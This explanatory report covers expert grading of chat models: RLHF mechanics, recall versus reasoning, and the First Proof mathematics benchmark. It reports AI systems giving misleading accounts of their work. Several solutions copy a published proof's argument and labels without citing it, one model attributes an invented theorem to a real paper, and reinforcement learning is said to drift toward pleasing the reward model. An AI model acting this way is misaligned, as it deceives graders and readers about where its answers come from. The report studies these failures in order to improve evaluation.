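# Expert grading of chat models: telling recalled answers from sound reasoning

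## How graders' judgements train a chat model, and what recall and reasoning mean

A language model is a program that produces text piece by piece. A chat model is a language model that its developers have trained further to answer questions and carry out requests. Much of this further training relies on human judgement. People write sample answers, pick the better of two answers or list what a good answer should contain, and the training then makes the model more likely to give the kinds of answer that were graded well. The people who judge are called graders, and an expert grader has professional or research training in the subject.

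A grader who marks a correct answer to a physics problem usually sees only the text. The model may have worked the problem out, reproduced a solution from its training data, or guessed. Recall means producing an answer, or its decisive step, from stored training material without working it out for the question asked. Reasoning means producing an answer by steps that would change if the details of the question changed. The difference matters for training because the model is trained on the grades, and a recalled answer can earn the same grade as a reasoned one.

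### From predicting text to answering questions

Training begins with pretraining. Developers feed the model an enormous quantity of text, mostly from the web, and adjust it to predict each next token (a word or piece of a word) from the ones before. The result is a base model, which can continue a document well but is poor at conversation. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025), a textbook on the later stages of training, compares two models' responses to the prompt "The president of the united states in 2006 was". The base version of Meta's Llama 3.1 405B gave George W. Bush's name and then continued with text about the governor of Florida, an executive order and a convention on plant varieties. Tülu 3 405B, which had been through the later stages, replied in two sentences with Bush's name and his dates in office.

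A model also picks up most of the material it can recall during pretraining. Web text includes many textbook proofs and exam papers with their solutions, and a model can later reproduce some of this. Researchers call it contamination when a test's questions or answers appear in a model's training data.

The later stages are forms of fine-tuning, which is further training of an already trained model on chosen examples or rewards. The classic account is the InstructGPT paper, *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022). It describes how OpenAI turned its base model GPT-3 into one that follows instructions. OpenAI used the same methods for ChatGPT, with small changes to the data collection. The team used a screening test to hire about 40 contractors, who wrote demonstrations, which are answers of the sort the model ought to give. This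 set had about 13,000 prompts. As in pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token, but the tokens are now those of a contractor's answer, so it learns to imitate contractors answering questions.

A demonstration gives the model one good answer to imitate, but no information about which other answers are worse. So the next step collects preference comparisons, in which a grader sees several answers to the same prompt and chooses between them. OpenAI's contractors ranked four to nine answers at a time, for about 33,000 prompts. A ranking of four contains six pairwise comparisons and a ranking of nine contains 36, so ranking produces many comparisons quickly. Any two of the contractors who produced the training data agreed 72.6% of the time. Ouyang and colleagues considered that quite high for such a complex task, though it also means that two contractors disagreed on more than a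 quarter of the comparisons.

People cannot rank every answer a model produces during training, so developers train a second model, the reward model, to predict how graders would judge an answer they have not seen. It takes a prompt and an answer and outputs one number, the reward. According to the survey *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), the reward model is typically a small network on top of the last layer of a pretrained language model.

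The link between those numbers and the graders' choices is the Bradley-Terry formula, an equation for the chance that one item beats another. Write r_A for the reward of answer A and r_B for the reward of answer B. Then

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B)))

If the two rewards are equal, the exponential is 1 and the formula gives 50%. If A's reward is higher by 1, exp(−1) is about 0.37 and 1/1.37 is about 73%, so the reward model predicts that graders will choose A about 73 times in 100. A gap of 2 gives 88%. Training starts from the graders' known choices and adjusts the reward model to make those choices as probable as possible. The penalty for each comparison is minus the logarithm of the probability that the reward model gave to the answer the grader chose. The penalty is 0.31 if the chosen answer's reward is higher by 1 and 1.31 if it is lower by 1, and it keeps growing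 as the reward model favours the rejected answer more strongly.

The formula uses only the gap between the two rewards, so adding ten to every reward changes nothing. This is why the InstructGPT team could shift the whole scale so that the contractors' own demonstrations averaged zero. More important for this report, each answer gets a single number, so the reasons for a grader's choice are lost unless someone has recorded them separately. One grader may have preferred A because its proof held together, and another because it was shorter and had nicer headings, but both choices push r_A up in the same way.

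The last stage of the recipe is reinforcement learning, training in which the model produces answers and is adjusted towards those that earn more reward. InstructGPT used about 31,000 prompts here with no human labels at all. The model wrote an answer, the reward model scored it, and the training made high-scoring answers more probable. Left alone, this process drifts into text that pleases the reward model and nobody else, so the team subtracted a penalty for moving away from the model trained on demonstrations. The quantity to maximise for a prompt x and answer y was, in its basic form,

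r(x, y) − β log(π_new(y | x) / π_old(y | x))

where π_new and π_old are the probabilities that the new and old models give to that answer, and β sets how much drifting costs. An answer that has become ten times more probable than it used to be loses about 2.3β from its reward.

Training on graders' judgements worked well enough to change the field. Contractors preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT model to those of the original GPT-3, which was more than 100 times larger. When the two models were the same size, contractors preferred InstructGPT's answers about 85% of the time.

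Training on human judgements is older than chat models. Lambert traces it to a system called TAMER, in which people scored an agent's actions one after another, and to a 2017 paper by Christiano and colleagues, in which people compared short stretches of play in Atari games and a program learned the game from their choices. Researchers applied the method to language models in 2019. Developers now fine-tune on demonstrations, then on preferences, and then add reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, which suits tasks such as mathematics and code where a program can check the result. This kind of reward doesn't need a human to grade the final answer, but it doesn't show how the model reached that answer.

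*LIMA* proposed that a model acquires nearly all its knowledge and ability in pretraining and afterwards learns mainly which format to use with users. Lambert thinks this is wrong, and points to base models that, after reinforcement learning on mathematics problems, begin to write out long chains of reasoning and score higher on a range of other reasoning tests. Lambert thinks the lighter recipes for later training draw out ability that was already latent. One piece of evidence is OLMoE, a small open model whose average benchmark score rose from 35 to 48 when its developers changed only the later training. If that view is even partly right, graders are often choosing among things a base model can already do, which may include both reciting a solution and working one out.

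### From general raters to paid professionals

The InstructGPT contractors recorded more than a ranking. They gave each answer an overall quality score from 1 to 7 and marked eleven yes-or-no items, including whether it followed the instruction, made things up, gave harmful advice or expressed a moral judgement. No item covered whether an argument was sound. That was reasonable at the time, since nearly half the prompts asked for some kind of writing and few called for a derivation. As a result, though, a sound proof and a plausible but unsound one could receive the same marks, unless the contractor's general impression of them differed.

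Grading by general impression worked less well as the models improved. beSpacific's *Laid-off lawyers, history PhDs, scientists now part of a miserable gig economy* quotes at length from a report by The Verge and New York Magazine on how AI companies responded. Chatbots trained on such grades sounded intelligent but made too many mistakes for people to depend on them. Software was the exception, because a computer can check whether code runs. For other kinds of work, the companies set out to create tests and paid professionals to write exacting criteria for a job well done. A rubric is a list of such criteria, weighted and written for one prompt or task.

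This is now a large business. Mercor, one of the companies that recruit the experts, pays 30,000 contractors more than $4 million a day, or over $130 each, according to The Star's *The work of helping AI destroy work* (2026). *Organizing human intelligence for the entire economy* (Foody, 2026), by Mercor's chief executive, puts the company's network at more than five million experts and its valuation at $20 billion. The first figure counts paid contractors and the second counts the whole network, so the first is the better guide to how many people are at work on a given day.

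Professionals have expertise that the general raters of 2022 mostly lacked. A mathematician can see that one step of a proof does not follow from the last, and may also recognise a standard textbook proof. These skills help only if the grading form has a place to record what the mathematician noticed. The form needs more than one such place, because "good reasoning" covers several separate things.

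### Four questions behind one grade

Graders who say that a model "reasoned well" may mean that the answer is correct, that the written derivation is sound (its premises are true or given, and its steps establish the answer), that those steps produced the answer, or that the material is new rather than reproduced.

The difference between these questions is easiest to see in a small example. The sum of the first 50 odd numbers is 2,500, and a current chat model will get this right almost every time. We can imagine four answers to this problem and suppose that we know how each came about, though a grader would not.

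In a recited proof, the model reproduces a proof from its training data that the first n odd numbers add up to n², along with the example of the first 50. The first odd number is 1, which is 1². If the first n odd numbers add up to n², then adding the next one, 2n + 1, gives n² + 2n + 1, which is (n + 1)². So the rule holds for every n, and the first 50 add up to 50², or 2,500. Every line is true and the conclusion follows, but the model recalled the whole proof and the answer without working out either.

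In the case of lucky errors, the model reaches the right answer because its mistakes cancel. It writes that the numbers from 1 to 100 add up to 5,000, that half of them are odd, and that the odd ones therefore add up to 2,500. The total is actually 5,050, and the odd numbers make up slightly less than half of it, because the even ones add up to 2,550. Still, the model did use these steps. If it had put the total at 6,000, it would have answered 3,000.

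In the *decorated number* case, the model has memorised 2,500 as the answer to this question and composes an argument to go with it. It pairs 1 with 99, 3 with 97, and so on up to 49 with 51, which makes 25 pairs that each add up to 100, for a total of 2,500. The argument is sound and its exact wording is new, but the model had settled on 2,500 before composing it.

In the miscount example, the model correctly calculates that the odd numbers from 1 to 99 average 50, but it counts 49 of them instead of 50 and answers 2,450. The method is right and the model carried it out for this question, but the result is wrong.

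| Answer | Correct? | Sound? | Did the steps produce it? | New or reproduced? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recited proof | Yes | Yes | No | Reproduced |
| Lucky errors | Yes | No | Yes | New |
| Decorated number | Yes | Yes | No | Stored number, new argument |
| Miscount | No | No | Yes | New |

A grader who checks only the final number, like an automatic checker in reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, passes everything except the miscount. This is a bit perverse, since the miscount contains a better idea than the lucky errors do. A competent grader who reads the derivation will catch the false total of 5,050 written as 5,000, and will see that the miscount is one slip away from a good solution.

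But a grader cannot determine the last two columns by reading the answer. A model that formed the pairs, counted them and so got 2,500 could have written exactly the same paragraph about 25 pairs as one that recalled the decisive step, and skill in arithmetic would not help a grader tell which had happened. The recited proof is a little easier to identify, because someone might know the textbook. Even then, a familiar proof is weak evidence of recall, since a short problem has only a few natural solutions and anyone who works it out is likely to find one of them.

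*Measuring AI Reasoning* (Nwadike, Iklassov and colleagues, 2026), a guide for researchers who test models, makes some of the same distinctions. It calls a written derivation *valid* if its steps are correct under the rules of the subject and consistent with each other and with the conclusion, which is close to soundness as defined above. It calls a derivation *faithful* if it reflects the information the model relied on to reach its answer. The lucky errors are faithful but invalid, and the decorated number is the reverse.

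The guide also ranks the evidence that studies offer for claims about reasoning. The weakest evidence comes from studies that report only whether final answers were right. Next come studies that print the model's working without testing it. Nwadike and colleagues still count this evidence as weak, because a model can produce working after reaching an answer. Studies that check the steps rank higher, and the guide recommends also testing whether the steps influenced the answer. The guide covers novelty in its discussion of contamination and its advice to keep generating fresh problems, rather than as a separate level.

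Nwadike and colleagues also hold that validity, more than faithfulness, supports claims about reasoning ability. This seems too strong for a single answer, because the recited proof would pass any validity check and still be no evidence that the model can prove anything. The claim is much more plausible for a long series of unpublished problems, where the model has nothing to recite and must produce valid steps some other way.

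The InstructGPT team met a version of this difficulty in 2022, when they wanted to measure honesty. Judging whether a model is honest requires comparing what it writes with what it believes, and Ouyang and colleagues acknowledged that they could not infer a model's beliefs. They measured whether its statements were true instead. Experts who grade derivations can make the same kind of substitution. They can check from the page whether a derivation is sound, so they tend to judge that instead of where the answer came from.

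Recall is not a fault, and some questions require it. One of the guide's examples is a multiple-choice question that asks for the name of the fallacy of treating a lack of evidence as proof. The name is "appeal to ignorance", and no one could derive it from the question. Recall becomes a problem when a recalled answer is treated, in grading or training, as evidence that the model could solve a new problem that isn't in any book.

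### Can anyone separate the two?

A serious objection is that reasoning itself depends on memory. Someone who pairs 1 with 99 remembers that they add up to 100, remembers what an odd number is, and very probably remembers the pairing trick from school. Without anything stored in memory, they would have nothing to reason with. On this view, "recall" and "reasoning" are two ends of a scale, and it is a mistake to ask which of them produced an answer.

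The guide's own definitions give the objection considerable support. Nwadike and colleagues distinguish three ways of reaching a correct answer. Memorization is near-exact reproduction of a sequence the model has seen, and it tends to fail when the wording changes more than slightly. Comprehension is learned association that survives rewording but involves no step-by-step search. In their example, a question says that Sammy wants to go where the people are, and the link between "people" and "populated areas" is enough to pick the right option. Reasoning is a search through intermediate ideas, in which both the choice of the next step and the decision to stop depend on what the model has found so far. They also describe comprehension as the basis of reasoning. Since each step of a search is an association, a critic can fairly ask whether the search is anything more than a string of associations.

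(Recall, as defined earlier, is broader than memorization in the guide's sense. A model that has stored "the first n odd numbers add up to n²" and can produce it under any phrasing is recalling a rule, although it is not repeating a text.)

The boundary between reasoning and recall also moves with experience. Nwadike and colleagues imagine a model that has seen three school-style word problems and another that has seen 10,000. The first may still need real multi-step work to solve its fourth problem, while the second can solve its 10,001st by something like muscle memory. Nobody could identify the problem at which reasoning became recall, and the written solutions might look the same throughout.

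Even if the contrast between recall and reasoning is one of degree, as the objection says, it can be measured by changing the things an answer might depend on and checking whether the answer changes. The guide proposes a simple version for derivations. If the model relies on its written steps, then altering a step that ought to matter should alter the final answer in a predictable way. Changing 5,000 to 6,000 in the lucky errors example moves the answer to 3,000, while changing 25 pairs to 24 in the decorated number example leaves it at 2,500. Nwadike and colleagues turn this into a rate by making several such changes to each problem, counting the share that have the expected effect, and averaging over problems. A model whose answer responds as expected to three changes out of four scores 75% on that problem.

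A grader can also change the question, for instance by asking for the sum of the first 50 odd numbers without 37. A model that has only memorised the full sum, 2,500, will get this wrong, while one that does the addition will get 2,463.

This approach makes mixed cases less puzzling. The model that has stored the n² rule and substitutes 50 can also correctly give 3,600 as the sum of the first 60 odd numbers, so its answer does depend on how many numbers there are. But the rule alone is not enough to find the sum of the first 50 odd numbers that are not multiples of three. Whether the original answer was recalled or reasoned then partly depends on how those words are defined, because the model recalled the rule but worked out the substitution. A grader who knows both facts knows what to expect of the model on the next question.

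The reply has significant limits. A model trained on 10,000 similar problems will easily handle a change of numbers, because the training problems varied in just that way. Passing such a test shows only that the answer depends on whatever the tester changed. To learn more, the tester has to change something that stayed the same across the training problems, which means knowing or guessing what was in the training data.

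An answer that doesn't change after a step is altered is ambiguous as well. The guide takes it as a sign that the written steps are only loosely tied to the computation behind them, and this is often right. But a capable model that finds "24 pairs" in its own working may recount and restore the 25. The answer then stays the same because the model checked it, which is nearly the opposite of reciting. To tell the two apart, a tester would need to read what the model writes after the altered step. Nwadike and colleagues report a related dispute over faithfulness tests that look for an explicit mention of every influence on the answer. Critics say that such tests confuse having an effect with being mentioned, and that a hint can affect the answer through the written reasoning without being named there.

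Theory gives another reason to take the written text seriously. A standard language model can do only a fixed depth of computation before it emits each token, however hard the question is. Mathematical results reviewed in the guide indicate that computations whose depth must grow with the length of the input, such as open-ended search, do not in general fit within that limit. Writing out intermediate steps gets round the limit, because the model can read back what it has written and continue from there. So on a long problem where each step depends on the one before, a model that has not stored the solution probably has to do some of its work in the text. The sum of the 50 odd numbers is a poor test of this, because it is short enough for a model to have the answer before it starts the explanation, and famous enough that the explanation itself may be recalled.

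## Setting questions whose answers were never published

A tester who wants to rule out recall can ask questions that experts have answered but not yet written about in public, because a model cannot recite a solution that nobody has published. The tester then only has to be confident that the training data lacks that particular solution, and does not need to know everything in the data, which is usually impossible. Research mathematics suits this method well because mathematicians often prove things months before they post them, and other mathematicians can check a proof line by line.

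First Proof, a project run by research mathematicians, has set three rounds of ten problems with unpublished answers in 2026. Nature described the second round as the first test to combine research-level questions, problems absent from the training data and formal grading by mathematicians.

### The trial run

The first batch, in February 2026, was an informal experiment. The organisers took ten questions from their own research, each with a proof of at most five pages. They posted the questions, let anyone work on them for a week while the answers stayed encrypted, and then released the solutions. They set no rules about human help and graded nothing, so the results are hard to interpret. OpenAI, for instance, noted in *First Proof submissions* that people had chosen some of its answers as the best of a few attempts. The mathematician Daniel Litt estimated in Scientific American's *As AI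 keeps improving, mathematicians struggle to foretell their own future* that the models had together solved maybe eight of the ten and also produced thousands of pages of garbage.

The trial did reveal an early case of uncited borrowing. The mathematician who posed the tenth problem reported in *The Future of Math Research in the Age of AI* that two AI systems had solved it with a published technique, which neither cited and which the mathematician's own solution did not use. The mathematician suspected a known result only because the two answers were so alike, and then had to track down the source. With only one answer to read, even the person who posed the problem might well have thought the model had devised the technique itself.

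### How the second batch worked

For the second batch, which ran from March to June 2026, the organisers controlled both the testing and the grading. They asked mathematicians for problems that needed a nonstandard insight and had a complete proof of at most eight pages, which had never appeared on the internet or in any public forum (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026, *First Proof Second Batch*). Contributors agreed not to discuss their problem with an AI system except under zero data retention, an arrangement in which the provider keeps no copy of what a user sends. Otherwise, a problem tried on a chat model might have ended up in a later model's training data. Before any system competed, each contributor also put their expectations on record in a statement of what was new in the proof, how it worked and how hard it was.

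A problem can be unpublished and still be easy to answer from published work. To catch such cases, the contributors tested their problems for a week in late April on versions of ChatGPT 5.4 and 5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7, with a limit of 30 minutes. The organisers then dropped two problems. In one case, the model's response immediately reduced the problem to a result in the literature. In the other, a model's search found a reference from which the answer followed quickly, and the author asked to withdraw the problem. Both contributors were specialists who had thought their problems worth submitting, so an expert's belief that nothing similar has been published is not very reliable.

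None of these models solved any of the ten problems that the organisers kept. The scores therefore show how systems did on problems that several strong models had already failed to solve, not on a random sample of research questions. The organisers could not screen the problems with ChatGPT 5.5 Pro because it was not available with zero data retention, but they later tested it alongside three harnesses, which are programs that call a model many times to draft, check and revise an answer. The harnesses came from academic teams at ETH Zurich and Aarhus, UCLA, and Princeton. The organisers ran all four systems themselves and gave each 24 hours and one attempt, with no human help.

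Thirty referees, three for each problem, met at Harvard in early June to grade the results. The organisers concealed each system's identity with an animal name, such as Ocelot or Badger, and gave every solution to two or three referees. The possible verdicts were essentially flawless, minor revisions, major revisions and rejection, and the first two counted as a pass. Some referees were unsure how to tell minor revisions from major ones, so the organisers told them to imagine a mathematician from the field fixing the error. The revisions were minor if the referee was so confident in the fix that nobody would need to review it. An editorial board then turned the referees' recommendations into one verdict per solution.

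A more important instruction for telling recall from reasoning was that a comprehensible and correct solution had to receive a grade of at least minor revisions, however bad its writing or citations. A correct proof that someone else had already published would therefore pass, even if the solution didn't cite the source.

The referees graded 39 solutions, one fewer than planned. Errors in OpenAI's interface had left ProofCouncil, the ETH-led team's harness, without an answer to Problem 6. Seven of the ten problems received a passing solution from at least one system. ProofCouncil passed on six, ChatGPT 5.5 Pro and the UCLA harness on five each, and the Princeton harness, which had technical faults, on one. Two other problems received solutions that needed major revisions. No system made substantial progress on Problem 4, in metric geometry.

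Some of the passing proofs are good evidence of reasoning. Problem 5 asked whether a certain equation driven by random noise can settle into more than one long-run pattern. ProofCouncil proved that it cannot, using a different approach from the human proof and establishing a somewhat stronger intermediate result. All three referees rated its proof essentially flawless. ChatGPT 5.5 Pro's proof for Problem 6 followed the same general strategy as the human proof, but the model seems to have worked out that strategy itself rather than recalled it. The human proof was unpublished, and its authors had described the argument in the closest related paper as very different from theirs.

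### The Möbius band problem

Problem 2, from Richard Schwartz of Brown University, shows how much an unpublished question can still leave open. Giving a strip of paper a half twist and joining its ends makes a Möbius band, but only if the strip is long enough for its width. Schwartz proved in a paper published in 2025 that the length must be more than √3 (about 1.73) times the width, which settled a conjecture from 1977.

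For First Proof, Schwartz posed a variant of the published theorem, which is about paper that bends smoothly and does not stretch. In the new problem, the strip is divided into triangles, and each is placed flat in space with the edge along the strip's border shortened and the other two lengthened. The task was to prove that √3 is still the limit.

Schwartz explained in an advance statement that the published theorem would not apply directly. A system would have to either devise its own proof or recognise that the earlier paper was relevant, understand its argument and adapt it to the new kind of map. Schwartz expected a good graduate student who knew the earlier proof to do this fairly quickly, while someone who did not know it might work on the problem for years. A correct solution unlike the earlier one would leave Schwartz "wildly impressed".

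Three of the four systems passed, and all three translated the earlier proof. ProofCouncil's solution followed it line by line in places, used its terms "T-patterns" and "bends", kept its labels B, T, D and H, and never cited it. The UCLA solution also kept the labels. It cited two much older authors on Möbius bands but not Schwartz, and one referee, evidently Schwartz, found the omission "pretty shocking". ChatGPT 5.5 Pro cited the paper only as background for the second half of its proof, although it was the first half that followed the paper. Abouzaid and colleagues wrote that a human who submitted such work would have been flagged for plagiarism. All three solutions received minor revisions under the rule about correct solutions.

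The shared names and labels are better evidence of borrowing than the shared argument. Two people working independently may find the same natural proof, but they have much more freedom in naming things, so a match in both terms and letters is hard to explain by chance.

The borrowing may be recall from training, but the systems could also read papers while they worked, because the organisers' machines allowed limited fetching of material such as PDFs. In *ProofCouncil*, Schmitt, Gehrunger and colleagues (2026) describe a harness in which one model writes the proof and another criticises it, and both could search the web. ProofCouncil may therefore have opened Schwartz's paper during the test. Abouzaid and colleagues describe the borrowing without saying how the paper's contents reached the solutions. First Proof published the systems' logs, and a recorded download of the paper would show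 that at least some of the material was available to copy. If a complete log contained no sign of the paper, recall would be the likelier explanation.

ChatGPT 5.5 Pro's prompt was one short paragraph plus the problem, but the organisers recorded about 100,000 input tokens for Problem 2. Most of that text must have come from somewhere else, perhaps from web searches or other tools. For Problem 6 they recorded fewer than 5,000, which leaves little room for a research paper. If that count is right, the model produced an essentially flawless proof without reading much. However, token totals don't identify what a system read, so we can't use them to determine where the Möbius argument came from.

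Recall and retrieval affect grading similarly, because in both cases the decisive step came from an existing text. They call for different precautions because a tester can switch off web access and run the problem again, but cannot switch off what a model has stored.

Copying and recall explain only part of these solutions. The Princeton harness came closer to plain recitation. It invoked Schwartz's theorem as though it already covered the new maps, which it does not, and the referees rejected the solution. The other three systems had to rework the argument for triangles that change shape, and the second half of ProofCouncil's solution also included a construction from six triangles that surprised the referees. But by Schwartz's estimate, the part the systems borrowed might otherwise have taken years.

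### What a missing citation can mean

The evidence was weaker on Problem 1, in computability theory. The UCLA and ChatGPT solutions resembled published work by the mathematician Turetsky but did not cite it. One referee thought it reasonably likely that the systems had known of this work, partly because the problem shared keywords with the title of one of Turetsky's papers. Shared keywords make it more likely that a search would find the paper, but they don't show that a system ran such a search or used what it found, so the referee worded the point conditionally, with an "if".

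On Problem 3, by contrast, a missing citation suggests that ProofCouncil did not know the related literature. The problem asks when a weighted sum of coin flips reaches its average with at least a certain probability. ProofCouncil gave a correct partial answer, which the referees judged new. Its criterion is a case of the Manickam–Miklós–Singhi conjecture, a well-known open problem about sums, and the referees criticised the solution for not making the connection. Had ProofCouncil made it, it could have used a published result to cover a further range of probabilities. A system copying from the literature on the conjecture would probably have taken that result too.

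References can also be false. ChatGPT 5.5 Pro's attempted proof of Problem 4 quoted a theorem essentially equivalent to the problem and attributed the theorem to a numbered proposition in a paper by Larry Guth, who had contributed the problem. The paper contains no such statement. All three referees noticed, but a grader who trusted the reference would have mistaken the invented theorem for a useful result the model had recalled.

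Referees caught these faults because they knew the literature well, and one of them had apparently written the relevant paper for Problem 2. A mathematician from a neighbouring field could have confirmed that the Möbius proof was correct without recognising any of it. If contributors name the nearest published work in advance, as Schwartz did, the check depends less on happening to choose the right referees.

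### The third batch

In October 2026 First Proof tested five systems on ten new problems with proofs of up to 12 pages. About 30 referees again graded the solutions without knowing which system had written them. This time they gave separate scores for correctness, exposition (how clearly the solution is written) and attribution (whether it credits the existing work it relies on) (First Proof, *Third Batch Benchmark*, 2026). Referees no longer had to give a single verdict on a proof that was correct but failed to credit a source.

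*Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (2026) reports that correctness scores ranged from −1 to 1, and that a solution counted as correct at 0.5 or above. Unanswered problems scored zero. First Proof (2026) said in its press release that negative scores were meant to encourage systems to give no answer rather than a wrong one.

Suppose a right answer earns 1, a wrong one earns −1, and no answer earns 0. If a system has probability p of being right, its expected score from answering is p − (1 − p), or 2p − 1, so it has an incentive to answer only if p is more than one half. In the second batch, a system lost no points for a hopeless attempt or for an invented theorem like the one on Problem 4.

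| System | Underlying models | Correct, out of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| ProofCouncil | GPT-6 Astra Pro, GPT-6 Astra and others | 9 |
| GPT-6 Astra | GPT-6 Astra alone | 7 |
| MerLean | GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol | 4 |
| Siege | Claude Opus 5.5 | 3, with 5 left blank |
| Humanize | Kimi K3 | 0 |

Every problem was solved correctly by at least one system. OpenAI's model rose from five correct solutions to seven, and ProofCouncil from six to nine. (First Proof reports a gain of two for ProofCouncil, apparently because it counts the earlier problem that ProofCouncil lost to technical errors.) The improvement took only four months, though the comparison is rough because the problems were different. Siege, a harness from Anthropic, submitted five solutions, three of them correct. Humanize was the only entrant built on an open-weight model, one that anyone can download and run, and all of its solutions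 contained major errors.

Citation had improved more slowly. In June the referees had flagged missing or incorrect references in at least eight of ChatGPT 5.5 Pro's ten solutions. This time they judged the citations adequate in only four of GPT-6 Astra's ten solutions and seven of ProofCouncil's. Seven of GPT-6 Astra's solutions were correct, so at least three correct proofs did not properly credit the work behind them. Exposition was also weak. *From Solvers to Research* (Jiang, Liang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of AI systems for mathematics, notes that ProofCouncil received full marks for exposition on only four problems.

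An attribution score can help someone looking for recall, but it doesn't measure recall itself. A model can get full marks by recalling an entire argument and naming the source, or lose marks for not citing a known lemma that it worked out independently. GPT-6 Astra, ProofCouncil and MerLean also had web search switched on, so an uncredited idea in their solutions might have come from training, from a page they had just read or from their own working.

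### What an unpublished question cannot rule out

Abouzaid and colleagues observed that the systems tended to do best when a problem was structurally similar to results already in the literature. 王 (2026) reports in *最严苛数学能力测试结果出炉* that Lauren Williams, one of the organisers, thought the problems no system had solved were further from published work in topic and method, but not necessarily harder. If so, a score on unpublished problems partly measures how close the problems are to published work. Such a score is a fair measure of how useful a system would be to a mathematician, who can use an answer from any source, but it is less informative about what the system could do without a similar published proof to adapt.

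The method also depends on the setter knowing what has been published. In October 2025 an OpenAI vice president, Kevin Weil, announced that GPT-5 had solved ten unsolved problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. According to SiliconANGLE (2026), the model had found existing papers that were unknown to Thomas Bloom, who maintains the database of these problems. Bloom called the announcement "a dramatic misrepresentation", and Weil deleted it. Bloom had listed the problems as open in good faith, and a grader relying on his database would also have mistaken the published solutions for new ones.

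Questions that nobody has answered are harder to grade, though they might seem safer still. Schmitt and colleagues collected 30 open problems from researchers, mostly at ETH Zurich, and sent ProofCouncil's attempts back to them. Of the 21 attempts that were reviewed, five were complete solutions and two might have been, pending further checks. Two others correctly solved an easier problem than the one intended. The reviewers had no known proof for comparison, so they had to check everything from scratch, and sometimes only the person who had posed the question could see that the system had misread it.

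Each question also works only once. First Proof publishes its problems, the human and AI solutions, and the referees' reports, all of which can end up in the training data of later models, so it needs a new set of problems each time. The next set is due in January 2027. Each set takes considerable expert time. For the second batch, the organisers spent about three months selecting, testing and grading ten problems, and needed 30 referees for the grading. Unpublished research problems are practical for testing a finished model, but far too scarce to supply most of the grades for training one, since the reinforcement learning stage of InstructGPT alone used about 31,000 prompts.

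Some newly written tests ask for short answers to reduce the work of grading. *Benchmarks in Leipzig* (2026) collects 100 research-level questions from 49 mathematicians, each with a unique and well-defined answer. Many attempts can be marked quickly, but the marks reflect only the final answer, not the derivation.

Originality is the hardest thing to judge, even for experts with plenty of time. A referee can check that a proof is correct by working through it, but to establish that it is new, the referee must compare it with everything mathematicians have written, and sometimes with things they have only said. Schmitt and colleagues ran into this difficulty with one of Erdős's problems. The problem is to find the smallest possible number of different results when each number in a set of n whole numbers is divided by its greatest common divisor with each number in the set. The published bounds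 put this minimum between roughly n^(1/2) and n^(2/3). ProofCouncil found a construction that lowers the upper exponent to 1/2 in the limit, and human experts verified the proof.

However, according to the summary of a talk Imre Leader gave at Warwick in 2009, he and Béla Bollobás had shown that n^(2/3) was not the best possible bound. Schmitt and colleagues know of no written account of that work or of the bound it reached, so they don't claim priority over it, and nobody can compare the two proofs.

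## Choosing graders and measuring whether they agree

First Proof had only ten problems per round, so it could recruit three specialists for each. Companies that train chat models need thousands of grades in many subjects, so they hire contractors. Scale AI, which sells training data to AI developers, first used large numbers of contractors to label text and images. It has gradually added better-paid people with doctorates, nursing qualifications and other advanced degrees, according to Fortune's *openai is phasing out scale ai work following startups meta deal* (2025). The people who rate Google's AI products often have advanced degrees too, according to HR Grapevine's *'Cut off'* (2025).

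A grader's degree helps if the grader notices faults that other people miss. A developer also needs to know whether a second expert would notice the same faults. If not, the grade depends partly on who did the grading.

### What expertise adds

In 2012 the mathematics education researchers Inglis and Alcock recorded the eye movements of undergraduates and academic mathematicians who were deciding whether arguments were valid. Some of the arguments contained clear mistakes, and the validity of others was debatable. *Mathematical Proofs 101* (2018), which summarises the experiment, reports that all of the mathematicians rejected the clearly mistaken arguments, while the undergraduates did so only about half the time. The undergraduates spent more of their time than the mathematicians looking at formulae, and less of it checking whether each step followed from the previous one. The two groups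 did not differ significantly on the debatable arguments.

Other experiments with students had similar results. Weber (2008) describes one in which eight undergraduates judged several attempted proofs that if 3 divides n², then 3 divides n. They started at chance level but improved when the interviewers' questions made them reflect. In another experiment, only six of thirteen mathematics majors rejected a flawed proof in real analysis.

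The mathematicians' habit of checking the links between steps is useful for catching badly applied recall. In First Proof, for example, the Princeton harness misapplied Schwartz's theorem, which is true. A grader who checks only whether each statement looks familiar and correct could easily miss this error. The students' improvement under questioning suggests that a grading form with the question "does this step follow?" at each line might make up for some missing expertise, though probably not for ignorance of the subject.

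### Checking the graders

OpenAI gave the InstructGPT contractors a screening test before hiring them. A similar test for people who grade derivations would mix sound derivations with ones that contain known errors. In *Automated Feedback Generation for Undergraduate Mathematics*, Gohr, Lawn and colleagues (2026) built a set that could serve this purpose, although they meant it for evaluating a teaching tool. Three experienced students wrote 65 solutions to first-year exercises at Imperial College London and deliberately included common misconceptions in some.

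Even a short test can separate strong graders from weak ones. Suppose applicants must catch the error in at least nine of ten faulty derivations. An applicant who catches each error half the time has about a 1% chance of passing, while one who catches 95% of errors has a 91% chance. The test also needs sound derivations, because otherwise someone who rejects everything would get full marks. After hiring, the company can mix more of these test derivations into the ordinary work, unannounced, to find out who has stopped reading carefully.

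Seeded answers mostly test whether graders catch clear errors, because the people who write them need to be certain of the right verdict. The mathematicians in Inglis and Alcock's study rejected every clearly mistaken argument but did no better than undergraduates on the debatable ones. A perfect score on the seeded answers is therefore weak evidence of how a grader will treat a proof with a questionable gap.

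Graders also should not see irrelevant information, such as who wrote an answer. *The role of authorial context in mathematicians’ evaluations of proof* describes interviews in which nine mathematicians evaluated six arguments, presented as the work of fellow mathematicians or undergraduates. They judged identical arguments differently depending on the supposed author. A grader who knows that an answer came from a famous model may well judge it differently too. Blinding means withholding such information, as First Proof did with its referees.

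Blinding works less well if the models write very differently. In *GTBench*, Nader, Aljabea and colleagues (2026) hid the models' names from experts who graded proofs in graph theory, the mathematics of networks. But on the hardest problems, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite averaged 3,976 words per answer and GPT-5 averaged 243, so a grader would soon realise which answers came from the same model.

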